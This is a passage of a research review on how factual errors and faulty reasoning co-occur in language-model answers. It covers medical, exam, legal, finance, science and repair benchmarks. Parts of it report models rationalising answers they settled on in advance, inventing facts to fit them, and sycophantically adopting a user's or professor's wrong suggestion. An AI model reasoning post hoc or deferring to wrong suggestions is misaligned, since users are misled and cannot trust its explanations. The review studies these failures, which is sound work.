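Several medical studies assign each wrong answer one main cause. These labels show which faults experts or judges blame most often and how the mix changes as models improve, but they can't show which faults occur together in the same answer.

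Two of the senior gastroenterologists in Yang and colleagues' study classified all 928 responses that contained no useful diagnosis. The categories were lack of knowledge, ignoring key clues, misinterpreting key clues, inadequate diagnostic reasoning and refusal to answer. Five of the physicians who had taken the same test classified their own mistakes using a similar list.

| Who answered | Responses with no useful diagnosis | Lack of knowledge | Ignored key clues |
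|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 207 of 268 | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 186 of 268 | 32.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96 of 268 | 4.2% | 72.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90 of 268 | 0% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 of 268 | 0% | 39.1% |
| Five physicians | 224 of 335 | 64.3% | 10.7% |

Lack of knowledge accounted for almost none of the wrong responses from the three strongest models. Most of the rest involved ignoring or misinterpreting clues. Misinterpretation accounted for 54.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong responses, 38.9% of Claude 3 Opus's and 18.8% of GPT-4o's.

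These percentages are shares of each model's wrong responses, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that a model made that mistake more often. GPT-4o ignored key clues in about 70 responses and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 116, but ignored clues made up a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes because it made proportionally even fewer mistakes of other kinds.

The comparison with physicians has another problem, because the physicians knew whether they had heard of a disease, while the gastroenterologists had to infer from a model's answers whether it had information about one. An answer that omits a rare disease looks much the same whether the disease was absent from the model's training data or was present but not recalled.

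Recording only the main cause of a wrong response also leaves out faults that did less damage. None of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong responses had lack of knowledge as their main cause, yet 57 of its 268 responses, right and wrong together, contained invented details, which are not on the list of causes. Every response is labelled for whether it contains invented details, and every wrong one also has a main cause. A table combining the two could show whether the responses that ignore real clues also invent false ones.

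Examination questions give a different mix. In 2023 Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had reached the passing threshold of the US medical licensing examination, and early studies of Spain's examination for entry to specialist medical training put GPT-3.5 at about 51%. On the January 2026 version of the Spanish examination, GPT-5.2 answered 202 of 203 questions correctly. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested it and other models on that paper and on the equivalents for nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They had Claude Opus, as an LLM judge, choose a main cause for 253 wrong answers from four models:

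| Main cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 99 | 39.1% |
| Reasoning error | 68 | 26.9% |
| Confusion between two very similar options | 36 | 14.2% |
| Needed an image | 21 | 8.3% |
| Misread the case | 13 | 5.1% |
| Fault in the question or answer key | 12 | 4.7% |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1.6% |

Here knowledge gaps are the largest group, although the models are newer than those in the gastrointestinal study. This may be partly because many examination questions test recall, while the hospital cases gave the models a lot of evidence to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models, may also have skewed the totals towards knowledge gaps, since it got 124 questions wrong, compared with 44 for GPT-5.2. The judge more often attributed GPT-5.2's errors to reasoning or to confusion between similar options, which fits the pattern among the stronger models in the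 gastrointestinal study.

The split between knowledge and reasoning is uncertain, though. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet, labelled 231 of the same answers, it agreed only moderately with the first (kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Both judges belong to the same family as three of the four models they graded, and no clinician checked their labels. Some categories could also fit either kind of failure. For example, a model could choose the wrong one of two similar drugs because it lacks the knowledge to distinguish them or because it fails to apply that knowledge.

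The judge attributed only 1.6% of these wrong answers to hallucination, while the physicians in the gastrointestinal study found invented details in 37% of responses. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted hallucinations differently. The physicians recorded any invented detail, but the judge could record a hallucination only if it was the main reason for the wrong answer.

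### Right facts with wrong reasoning, and the reverse

Many answers contain factual errors or poor reasoning, but not both. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, created a category for reasoning errors "despite factual accuracy". They tested five models on 114 questions designed to prepare students for the Swiss medical licensing examination. They then asked again the questions that the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had got wrong, this time requesting an explanation with each answer. When an answer was still wrong, two doctors and a final-year medical student classified its explanation.

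One question described a boy who had cut his finger and could no longer bend either of its two outer joints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly explained which tendon bends which joint and said that both tendons must be affected. It then contradicted this by choosing the option in which only one tendon was cut.

The table below gives the reviewers' counts for this category, along with counts of similar mismatches from the physics and Spanish studies.

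| Answers examined | What the graders counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wrong answers, English prompt | Right facts, wrong reasoning | 9 of 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wrong answers, German prompt | Right facts, wrong reasoning | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4o's wrong answers, English prompt | Right facts, wrong reasoning | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-4o's wrong answers, German prompt | Right facts, wrong reasoning | 3 of 11 |
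| Right answers to hard physics questions | At least one false step | 24 of 154 |
| Right answers to hard physics questions | An argument that fails to support the answer | 2 of 154 |
| GPT-5.2's right answers on Spanish health examinations | A false statement in the explanation | 2 of 238 |

The Swiss counts are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 87% for 9 out of 13 and about 19% to 68% for 5 out of 12, so the apparent difference between the two models could be chance. The English and German rows mostly cover the same questions, so we can't treat them as separate evidence. Three of the questions have debatable official answers.

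Deciding whether an explanation is factually accurate can also be difficult, as it was with the cold-air answer. One of those three questions asked which extra vaccination a boy with eczema needed. GPT-4o correctly said that his damaged skin barrier increased his risk of infection, then claimed that a flu vaccination would also reduce bacterial skin infections. The reviewers described this as a true fact followed by a wrong conclusion and called it a reasoning error. Another grader might call the vaccine claim a false medical fact.

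The sample also contains only wrong answers, which makes mismatches of this kind more common even when the labels are perfect. So the Swiss study shows that correct facts don't guarantee sound reasoning, but it doesn't show whether reasoning fails more often when the facts are wrong.

In the physics and Spanish studies, few of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues classified the false step in each of their 24 cases. In 8, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected. In 7, it was in an extra remark, and in 7 more it was a slip in the numbers or algebra too small to change the answer. In the remaining 2, the argument didn't support the conclusion.

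In one of these, the question asked in part whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it gave the fall in amplitude, a different quantity, as the reason. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of calculated values were below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them as exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

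In the Spanish study, the judge found a false statement in 2 of the 238 right answers it examined (0.8%). Right answers with wrong reasoning were also rare in the risk-of-bias study. But both tasks offered a fixed set of answers, and the explanations in the Spanish study came from one very strong model. We also can't combine the Spanish study's right and wrong answers into one table, because the judge looked for any false statement in the right answers but for a single main cause of the error in the wrong ones.

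### How strong is the case for a correlation?

The case that factual errors and poor reasoning occur together is strongest in physics and mathematics, where one false step can change everything that follows. But the high phi in physics depends partly on counting a wrong final answer as a false step, and it doesn't separate false facts from bad inferences. The mathematics results use a score for the form of an argument. It is reasonable to expect the two kinds of error to occur together in these subjects, but none of these studies has measured how strongly they are associated.

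In medicine, there is little evidence that factual errors and poor reasoning occur together. Invented details in a response hardly predicted a wrong diagnosis, and when a strong model was wrong, experts often found that its facts were right but its reasoning had failed. If anything, these results suggest that knowing facts and reasoning well become less closely linked as models learn more medicine. None of the three medical studies tested whether bad reasoning correlates with false statements about medicine itself, so that correlation could still exist.

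For scholarly questions the codes exist but not the counts. In law, a researcher could work out the association from GreekBarBench's separate scores.

A direct test needn't be very large. If experts checked about 200 independent answers, some correct and some incorrect, for both false statements and bad inferences, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation (phi) of 0.2 between the two. They would need about 800 answers to have the same chance of detecting a phi of 0.1.

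## Why do factual and reasoning errors go together, and when do they separate?

Factual errors and poor reasoning could appear in the same answers for at least three reasons. A hard or unfamiliar question may make both more likely (a *common cause*). A false statement early in an answer may lead to a wrong conclusion later (*propagation*). Or a model may settle on an answer first and then produce false facts or faulty steps to support it (*rationalisation*).

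All three could produce the same table of counts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing and see what else changes:

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Make the question harder or more obscure | Both kinds of error become more common, but they are unrelated among equally hard questions |
| Propagation | Insert a false fact, or supply a missing one | Later steps and the conclusion change to match |
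| Rationalisation | Push the model towards a particular answer | The facts or steps change to support it |

Experiments show that propagation and rationalisation both happen, at least in some models. The evidence for a common cause is mostly correlational.

Propagation and rationalisation need not put both kinds of error in the same answer. If a model recalls a wrong value and calculates correctly with it, the result is wrong but the reasoning is sound. A grader who counts the wrong result as a reasoning error would record two kinds of error when there is only one. Rationalisation needs only one error, since either a false claim or a bad inference can lead to the chosen answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, avoids counting one kind of error as two by recording unsupported premises, invalid inferences and the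 reuse of earlier errors separately.

### Hard questions and runs of false claims

If difficulty explained the whole association between factual and reasoning errors, the association would disappear among equally difficult questions. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic test, difficulty explained only part of the link between right answers and faithful traces, although that test compared different scores from ours.

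False claims also cluster within a single answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. For Qwen3-8B, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim (1.71 times as high).

Some of this increase could come from the topic, because a model that knows little about a subject will get many claims about it wrong. The increase remained when Chakrabarti looked only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics the model got entirely wrong. But parts of a topic also differ in difficulty, and neighbouring claims are often about the same part. For example, a biography could get someone's career right and their childhood wrong without any one false claim causing the next.

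Answers also got worse as they went on. Qwen3-8B's rate of unsupported claims started at about 21% and nearly doubled by the end of a response. The difficulty of the topic can't explain this increase if it stays the same throughout the response, but a model may give the best-known facts first and the obscure ones later.

Chakrabarti then ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer. Where their predictions for the next word differed sharply, the program made the answering model less likely to pick words on which the difference was far from average. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models. Making the change only between one unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed.

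So the way a model picks words after a false claim affects whether it makes another. The evidence that the first false claim *causes* the second is weaker, because the first one stayed in the text with or without the intervention. The stronger model may also have added knowledge that the model writing the answer lacked. The study covers only factual claims, and the models wrote no reasoning traces, so it can't show whether false facts lead to bad inferences.

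### From a false premise to a wrong conclusion

Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues named a related pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024). As Chakrabarti describes it, a model commits to a claim early and then produces fluent arguments for it, even though it could recognise the claim as false when shown it on its own. This combines propagation with rationalisation, because later sentences both build on the early claim and justify it.

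*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail how premises and conclusions fail. It uses 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure, the rules for running a lawsuit, each with an explanation of the relevant law. Human annotators checked 120 reasoning traces, from four models answering the same 30 questions, and labelled every premise and then the conclusion.

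| | Wrong conclusion | Right conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false premise | 59 | 9 | 68 |
| No false premise | 11 | 36 | 47 |
| Total | 70 | 45 | 115 |

The 11 wrong conclusions without a false premise came from true premises that the annotators judged incomplete. Of the 36 right conclusions without a false premise, 35 had no error and one had incomplete premises. The table leaves out three traces in which the model chose the right option but misquoted it, and two missing from the published counts.

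Traces with a false premise reached the wrong conclusion 87% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, a correlation (phi) of 0.64. The difference between strong and weak models doesn't explain this, since GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the four, was wrong in 11 of its 12 traces with a false premise and in 1 of 17 without one. But some questions were probably harder than others, and harder questions could produce both false premises and wrong conclusions.

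The annotators used the label "wrong conclusion from false premises" whenever a trace had a wrong conclusion and at least one bad premise. They didn't check whether the premise led to the conclusion, so the label can include traces where the two were unrelated.

The bad premises were also rarely false facts in our sense. Of the 131 error labels that annotators gave to premises, 115 were for misinterpretation, which includes misapplying a rule and making wrong assumptions from the material provided. Only 8 were for invented or contradicted facts, and the other 8 were for irrelevant premises. This makes sense, since the models were given the law and didn't need to recall it. The study therefore mostly links early mistakes in reading or reasoning with wrong conclusions.

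Inserting an error into a trace tests more directly whether errors propagate. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic test, GLM-5.3's answer changed to match an altered value about half the time. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on five small models answering yes/no questions. Into traces that had led to right answers, they inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, every model switched to the wrong answer more than half the time.

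These experiments provide causal evidence that an error in a trace can produce a wrong answer, but not that it produces bad reasoning. A model that uses an altered number and gets a new result is reasoning correctly from a false premise.

A better test for our question would insert a false fact and then grade whether the later steps still follow from what came before. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a prompt that could supply the false fact by having a model invent a mathematical statement that looks helpful but is completely false.

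### Supplying the missing fact

*FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of knowledge and reasoning in finance, varied how much key knowledge the prompt contained. Removing this knowledge cut reasoning accuracy by about 28% for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, and supplying it raised their success rates. The paper concludes that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for successful reasoning.

This is good evidence that missing knowledge causes wrong answers, but weaker evidence that it causes bad inferences, because a model can apply the wrong formula correctly and still get the wrong answer. To test the second claim, a grader would have to score the inferences separately, with and without the supplied knowledge.

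Suppose a model gives the cold-air answer to the question about boiling water, and we then tell it that air pressure falls with altitude. If it switches to a correct explanation based on pressure, it probably made the bad inference because it didn't know that fact or failed to recall it. If it still gives the cold-air answer, the problem lies more in its reasoning.

Without an experiment like this, high rates of both errors don't show that one causes the other. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), a paper about a system for answering science questions, found reasoning errors in 92.78% of the problems the system failed and errors in applying knowledge in 88.66%. The paper reports that the two often occur together, and suggests that missing knowledge often shows up as faulty reasoning, while faulty reasoning interferes with using retrieved facts.

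That may be true, but the overlap doesn't show it. With rates this high, at least 81.4% of the failures must contain both errors (92.78 + 88.66 − 100), and we would expect 82.3% if the two were unrelated. The analysis also leaves out the problems that the system solved, so it has the selection problem described earlier.

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) uses an LLM judge to compare a model's wrong answer with a stronger model's right one. The judge attributes the failure to reasoning, knowledge or both, or marks it as unclear. Allowing "both" is better than recording a single main cause. But comparing two finished answers can't show whether supplying the missing fact would have fixed the reasoning, and we need to know that to distinguish between the explanations.

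### When the answer comes first

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, removing the reasoning should rarely change the answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing each reasoning trace with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time.

Researchers could predict the models' final answers from their internal activations before the models had written any reasoning. The predictions had an AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models generally gained more from reasoning step by step.

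Next, they pushed the models towards the wrong answer by adding a signal to these activations as the models wrote. This changed the answer more often than an equally strong push in a random direction did. GPT-5-mini then checked the changed answers for false premises and, separately, for conclusions that didn't follow.

In some of the traces, the model invented a fact and reasoned correctly from it. In one, it was asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible and was pushed towards answering "yes". It wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported that answer. In other traces, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. So rationalisation can produce a factual error without a reasoning error, or the reverse.

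Many traces had both faults, and these became relatively more common as the push got stronger. A strong push also damages a model's reasoning in general, and eventually stops it from giving a readable answer. This damage, which the experiment itself creates, may have caused both faults in some of those traces.

The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer. In traces with true premises, it may have changed only the last word. Cox and colleagues had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested, so their results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

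A misleading hint is a more natural way to push a model. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe. The study tested six models on about 3,000 questions with known answers and a similar number with no single right answer. Each question appeared once without a hint, once with the user suggesting an answer, and once with a Stanford professor suggesting it.

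Reasoning before answering usually made the models less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. When Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the professor's wrong answer 83.9% of the time if it replied directly and 20.7% of the time if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead switched more often when it reasoned first (25.1%) than when it replied directly (16.0%).

Feng and colleagues then looked at how three smaller models justified the answers they had accepted from a hint. On questions with a known answer, the models' reasoning was most often inconsistent. They began by supporting a different answer, or none, and then abruptly chose the suggested one. Invented facts and calculation errors were less common. On questions without a single right answer, the models mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

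These results suggest that rationalisation often introduces no factual errors. In an inconsistent trace, every stated fact can be correct and only the last step wrong. A one-sided argument is harder to classify because every statement may be true and every inference reasonable, yet the omissions make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

The two studies seem to disagree about when a model's answer is determined. Cox and colleagues could often predict the answer before the reasoning began. Feng and colleagues tracked which answer a model's activations favoured as it wrote, and found that the preference for the suggested answer could grow, shrink or reverse. Both studies used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the difference may come more from the tasks than from the models. About 40% of Feng and colleagues' questions with known answers were mathematics problems, which a small model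 can rarely solve without working through them.

Difficulty may also contribute to rationalisation. Models usually accepted wrong suggestions more often on questions they had got wrong without a hint. o3-mini, a reasoning model, accepted the professor's suggestion on 26.8% of those questions and 11.6% of the ones it had originally got right. A hard question could therefore lead to factual errors directly and to bad reasoning by making the model easier to sway.

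### Errors that the model abandons

Reasoning models often try an approach, detect a problem and start again, so a trace can contain many errors that don't affect the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used language models to divide 1,260 traces into short steps and record which earlier steps each step depended on. An LLM judge then checked whether the reasoning steps were logically correct.

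For mathematics and science, they sorted the faulty steps into three groups: those that never fed into a final answer, those that fed into a correct answer, and those that fed into a wrong one. The mathematics problems came from the AIME competition, and the science questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Questions | Model | Faulty steps | Never used | Used, answer right | Used, answer wrong |
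|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| AIME | GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPQA | GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
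| GPQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The first three models in each half of the table are reasoning models. Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of these models' faulty steps never reached an answer, which matches the plain average of their six rows. Counting every faulty step equally gives about 82% for AIME and 83% for GPQA.

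To see why steps went unused, the researchers read 30 of them. In 12 cases the model had switched to a different strategy, and in 10 it had corrected a mistake in the step. Three steps belonged to an assumption that the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant to the problem. In the remaining three, the automatic labelling had missed a connection to the answer.

We can learn more about how errors propagate from the steps that an answer depends on. Lee and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice format makes a right answer more likely despite an error. For example, a model could write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still choose the right option. GPQA questions have four options, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is far less likely on AIME.

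They offer this to explain why GPT-oss-120B and the two non-reasoning models left fewer errors unused on AIME than on GPQA. But DeepSeek-V3 left more unused on AIME (90.0%) than on GPQA (28.9%). The explanation fits better with the errors that the models did use. For all three models, a larger share of these led to a right answer on GPQA than on AIME: 31% versus 9% for GPT-oss-120B, 38% versus 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and 16% versus 0% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the AIME figures are based on only about 20 steps.

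The judge also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 153 steps it had marked as faulty, 30 had no error. A sound step flagged by mistake would look like a harmless error if it led to a right answer. Only about 6% of the reasoning models' flagged steps fall into that group, so false alarms could make up much of it. The figure for unused errors is more reliable, since it barely changed (89.3% and 89.7%) when Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 doing the labelling.

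The study also separates new errors from sound inferences based on earlier errors. Among the steps that DeepSeek-R1 commented on favourably in its AIME traces, 20.0% were sound inferences from an earlier error and 2.4% were new errors. Errors therefore often spread from step to step within a trace, even though most never reach the answer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes studies in which reasoning models tended to amplify inaccuracies in their traces instead of correcting them, and hallucinated more often on tests of factual knowledge. The type of task may partly explain why results on self-correction differ. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't catch a wrong date by rereading its trace if it has no other source for the date.

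Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions that established that training a model to reason better makes it less factually accurate.

### Errors that cancel out

In the legal study by Mishra and colleagues, human annotators found 9 right answers that came from false premises in 120 traces. This is the closest evidence on how often errors cancel out, as they do in the reversed-pressure answer.

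However, when an automatic grader based on GPT-4o assessed all 175 questions, its most common error label for both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o was "right conclusion from false premises". The annotators had found only one such case in 30 traces from GPT-4-turbo. The grader was probably too strict, since it rejected 16 of the 120 GPT-4-turbo premises that the annotators considered sound, and wrongly rejecting a single premise is enough to put a flawless trace in this category.

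A correct label after two errors could mean that the errors cancelled out, that another premise supported the answer by itself, or that the model ruled out the other options. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on patterns from similar examples in their training data.

A researcher could test whether two errors cancelled out by correcting one and leaving the other. If they had, the conclusion that follows from the premises should now be false. For example, correcting only the first premise of the reversed-pressure answer gives "Air pressure falls with altitude. Higher pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature." These premises falsely imply that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain.

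## How often are wrong answers still relevant to the question?

The reversed-pressure answer stays on topic even though its premises are false, and many real answers may do the same. The Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, the largest study to score the same answers separately for relevance and accuracy, found almost no connection between the two scores. Some smaller medical studies found a strong connection, so the result seems to depend on the task and on how raters define relevance.

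### Relevant answers about Colombian law

Law students and a legal team wrote the 737 free-text questions, and specialists reviewed them. Most of the questions (682) call for a short answer about a law or ruling, and the other 55 pose a legal problem to analyse. The same 15 models also answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Here are their average scores, in order of relevance:

| Model | Relevance | Correctness | Multiple-choice accuracy |
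|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.824 | 0.340 | 0.672 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.811 | 0.309 | 0.584 |
| Command R | 0.797 | 0.329 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.792 | 0.451 | 0.859 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.790 | 0.364 | 0.721 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.785 | 0.359 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.785 | 0.342 | 0.708 |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.778 | 0.330 | 0.695 |
| GLM 4.6 | 0.772 | 0.387 | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.763 | 0.408 | 0.803 |
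| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.447 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.745 | 0.389 | 0.856 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.428 | 0.869 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.732 | 0.354 | 0.754 |

On scales from 0 to 1, every model in the study averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance, but none averaged more than 0.451 for correctness. A correctness score of 0.45 means that the average answer only partly matched the expert's, not that 45% of the answers were right, so the study has no simple count of answers that were wrong but relevant.

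Of the 11,055 answers, 39.2% scored below 0.3 for correctness and only 5.9% scored above 0.7. The correlation between correctness and relevance scores was just 0.08, so the answers with low correctness scores must have been almost as relevant as the others. When calculated separately for each model, the correlation averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.04 to 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.25 would mean that relevance accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

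A ceiling effect could explain such a low correlation even with average relevance scores of 0.73 to 0.82, because automatic scores can fall below 1 when people see nothing wrong. *ragR* (2026), which presents a software package for grading answers based on documents, compared a similar automatic score with human ratings in three experiments of 30 questions each. In two of them, the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, while the automatic score averaged 0.95 and 0.88.

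If the Colombian answers were like this, we could learn little from the 0.08 about whether off-topic answers are more likely to be wrong, but the wrong answers would still be on topic.

### Are the most relevant models the least correct?

The correlation of −0.46 across the 15 models suggests that models with more relevant answers tended to be less correct. This is much weaker evidence than the result for individual answers. With only 15 models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). Removing a single model can also change the correlation considerably, to −0.36 without Nova Lite or −0.64 without GPT-5.4. The relevance ranking also depends on small differences, since the highest and lowest averages are only 0.09 apart.

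Length could explain part of the pattern. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5, and models that wrote more scored higher for correctness (a correlation of 0.78 across models and 0.21 across answers). Manrique and colleagues suggest that stronger models include more correct content, which raises their score. Short answers, meanwhile, may seem more direct, which would fit Qwen2.5 72B having the highest relevance score and Claude Opus 4.5 the second lowest. But GPT-5.4 had the fourth-highest relevance score despite its long answers (137 words on average). The study doesn't report how length correlates with relevance, so we can't tell how much of the −0.46 length explains.

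Correctness and relevance can also be positively correlated. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition between systems that look up documents before they answer. The organisers rated the answers of 13 leading teams by hand for relatedness, coverage and quality, and compared these ratings with an LLM judge's scores for correctness. Across teams, the correlation between correctness and relatedness was 0.60, even though most teams scored extremely high on relatedness. Correctness was more strongly correlated with coverage (0.82) and quality (0.85).

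Both sets of systems are small, and the organisers had chosen their 13 teams for high correctness scores. The two results give no good reason to think that models that give more relevant answers are generally less accurate, but the law result shows that a relevance score would be a poor way to choose a model for legal questions.

### How bad were the legal answers?

The automatic scores probably understate the quality of the answers. In the blind check of the more detailed automatic judge, a legal expert and two students reviewed 323 of its decisions. They gave the answers an average of 2.85 out of 5 for legal adequacy, compared with the judge's 2.32. They rated 41.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge rated only 8.8% as useful and failed to identify about four in five of the answers the reviewers found useful.

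So even the more generous graders found more than half of these answers of little use. The team checked legal adequacy and citations but didn't rate relevance. Its check supports the claim that many of the answers were poor, but the evidence that the poor answers were on topic comes only from automatic scores.

A legal answer can cite real law and still be wrong. On a subset of 350 questions, the detailed judge classified 5,140 citations of specific legal rules. It found 53.2% correct and 1.6% non-existent. The other 45.2% referred to a real rule that didn't support the model's claim. A reader who looked up one of these rules would find it, but would have to understand it to notice the mistake.

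The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but compared with the human team, it was harsher on its own answers than on most others. The team and the judge agreed in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation.

### Questions that ask for one exact fact

The lowest-scoring free-text questions show most clearly how an answer can be relevant but wrong. Seven of the ten hardest ask for a single fact. Three of these ask which judge was responsible for a ruling, and four ask which article of a 2022 law covers some aspect of conciliation, a way of settling disputes without a trial. For example, one asks who wrote ruling T-323 of 2024, which deals with the use of AI in the courts. The correct answer is Juan Carlos Cortés González, and an answer that names any other judge is completely wrong but still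 fully relevant. The models' average correctness score on this question was 0.07.

The models had no internet access or search tools, so some of these questions were nearly impossible. The hardest, with an average score of 0.04, was who wrote a 2025 ruling that came too late to be in the models' training data. But a similar question about a 2003 ruling scored only 0.07, so recent dates don't fully explain the low scores. Manrique and colleagues think the models retain legal texts approximately rather than exactly.

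The study also concludes that models do worst on exact facts, not legal reasoning. The average scores for different types of short question only partly support this. Naming the judge (0.24) and saying whether a law exists (0.28) had the lowest scores, but three types that the study classes as complex reasoning scored only slightly higher: analysing the facts of a case (0.29), finding its central legal basis (0.31) and identifying the legal problem (0.32). Explaining the difference between two concepts had the highest score (0.51).

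The scoring is also harsher on one-fact questions. A long analysis can get partial credit for matching some of the expert's claims, but an answer with the wrong article number has little else to credit. All 15 models scored higher on the 55 longer legal problems than on the short questions, averaging 0.475 compared with 0.364. Answers to the longer problems averaged 308 words, compared with 91 for the short questions.

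### When the model has documents to work from

If missing facts cause most of the gap between relevance and correctness, supplying the right documents should narrow it. *RAGalyst* (2025) tested question answering with supplied documents in three subject areas. Correctness scores were between 0.85 and 0.87, and relevance scores were between 0.92 and 0.94. The gap was therefore less than 0.1, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the models in the Colombian study.

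We can't attribute all of this improvement to the documents, because the two studies used different questions and scoring methods. Some of the remaining gap may not reflect false claims. According to GPT-5's analysis of imperfect correctness scores, most of the answers scoring above 0.75 had lost marks for being too specific. Answers with lower scores more often had several faults.

A system can also retrieve documents and then make little use of them. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on 47 scientific questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest score for relevance (0.756) but only 0.417 for faithfulness to the sources it cited. The paper concludes that the model answered mainly from what it had learned in training. Poor sourcing doesn't necessarily mean the answers were wrong, since a statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't cover the subject. GPT-5.5 also generally led the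 official leaderboard.

### Complete, practical and wrong repair advice

A wrong answer can seem thorough and easy to follow as well as relevant. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, tested whether advice that seems thorough and easy to follow is also correct. They collected 991 questions from Reddit about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Experienced technicians wrote a reference solution for each. Six models answered every question in English and in Bangla, which produced 11,892 responses.

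GPT-5.4 mini, acting as the judge, rated correctness, completeness and practicality from 1 to 5 and marked each response as safe or unsafe. It didn't score relevance. An irrelevant response would get the lowest mark for correctness, but so would one that was on topic and badly wrong. The study therefore can't show how often wrong repair advice addresses the question. It does show how the other scores relate to each other:

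| Pair of scores | Correlation across responses |
|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 0.17 |
| Correctness and practicality | 0.11 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.10 |
| Completeness and safety | 0.27 |
| Completeness and practicality | 0.57 |
| Practicality and safety | 0.63 |

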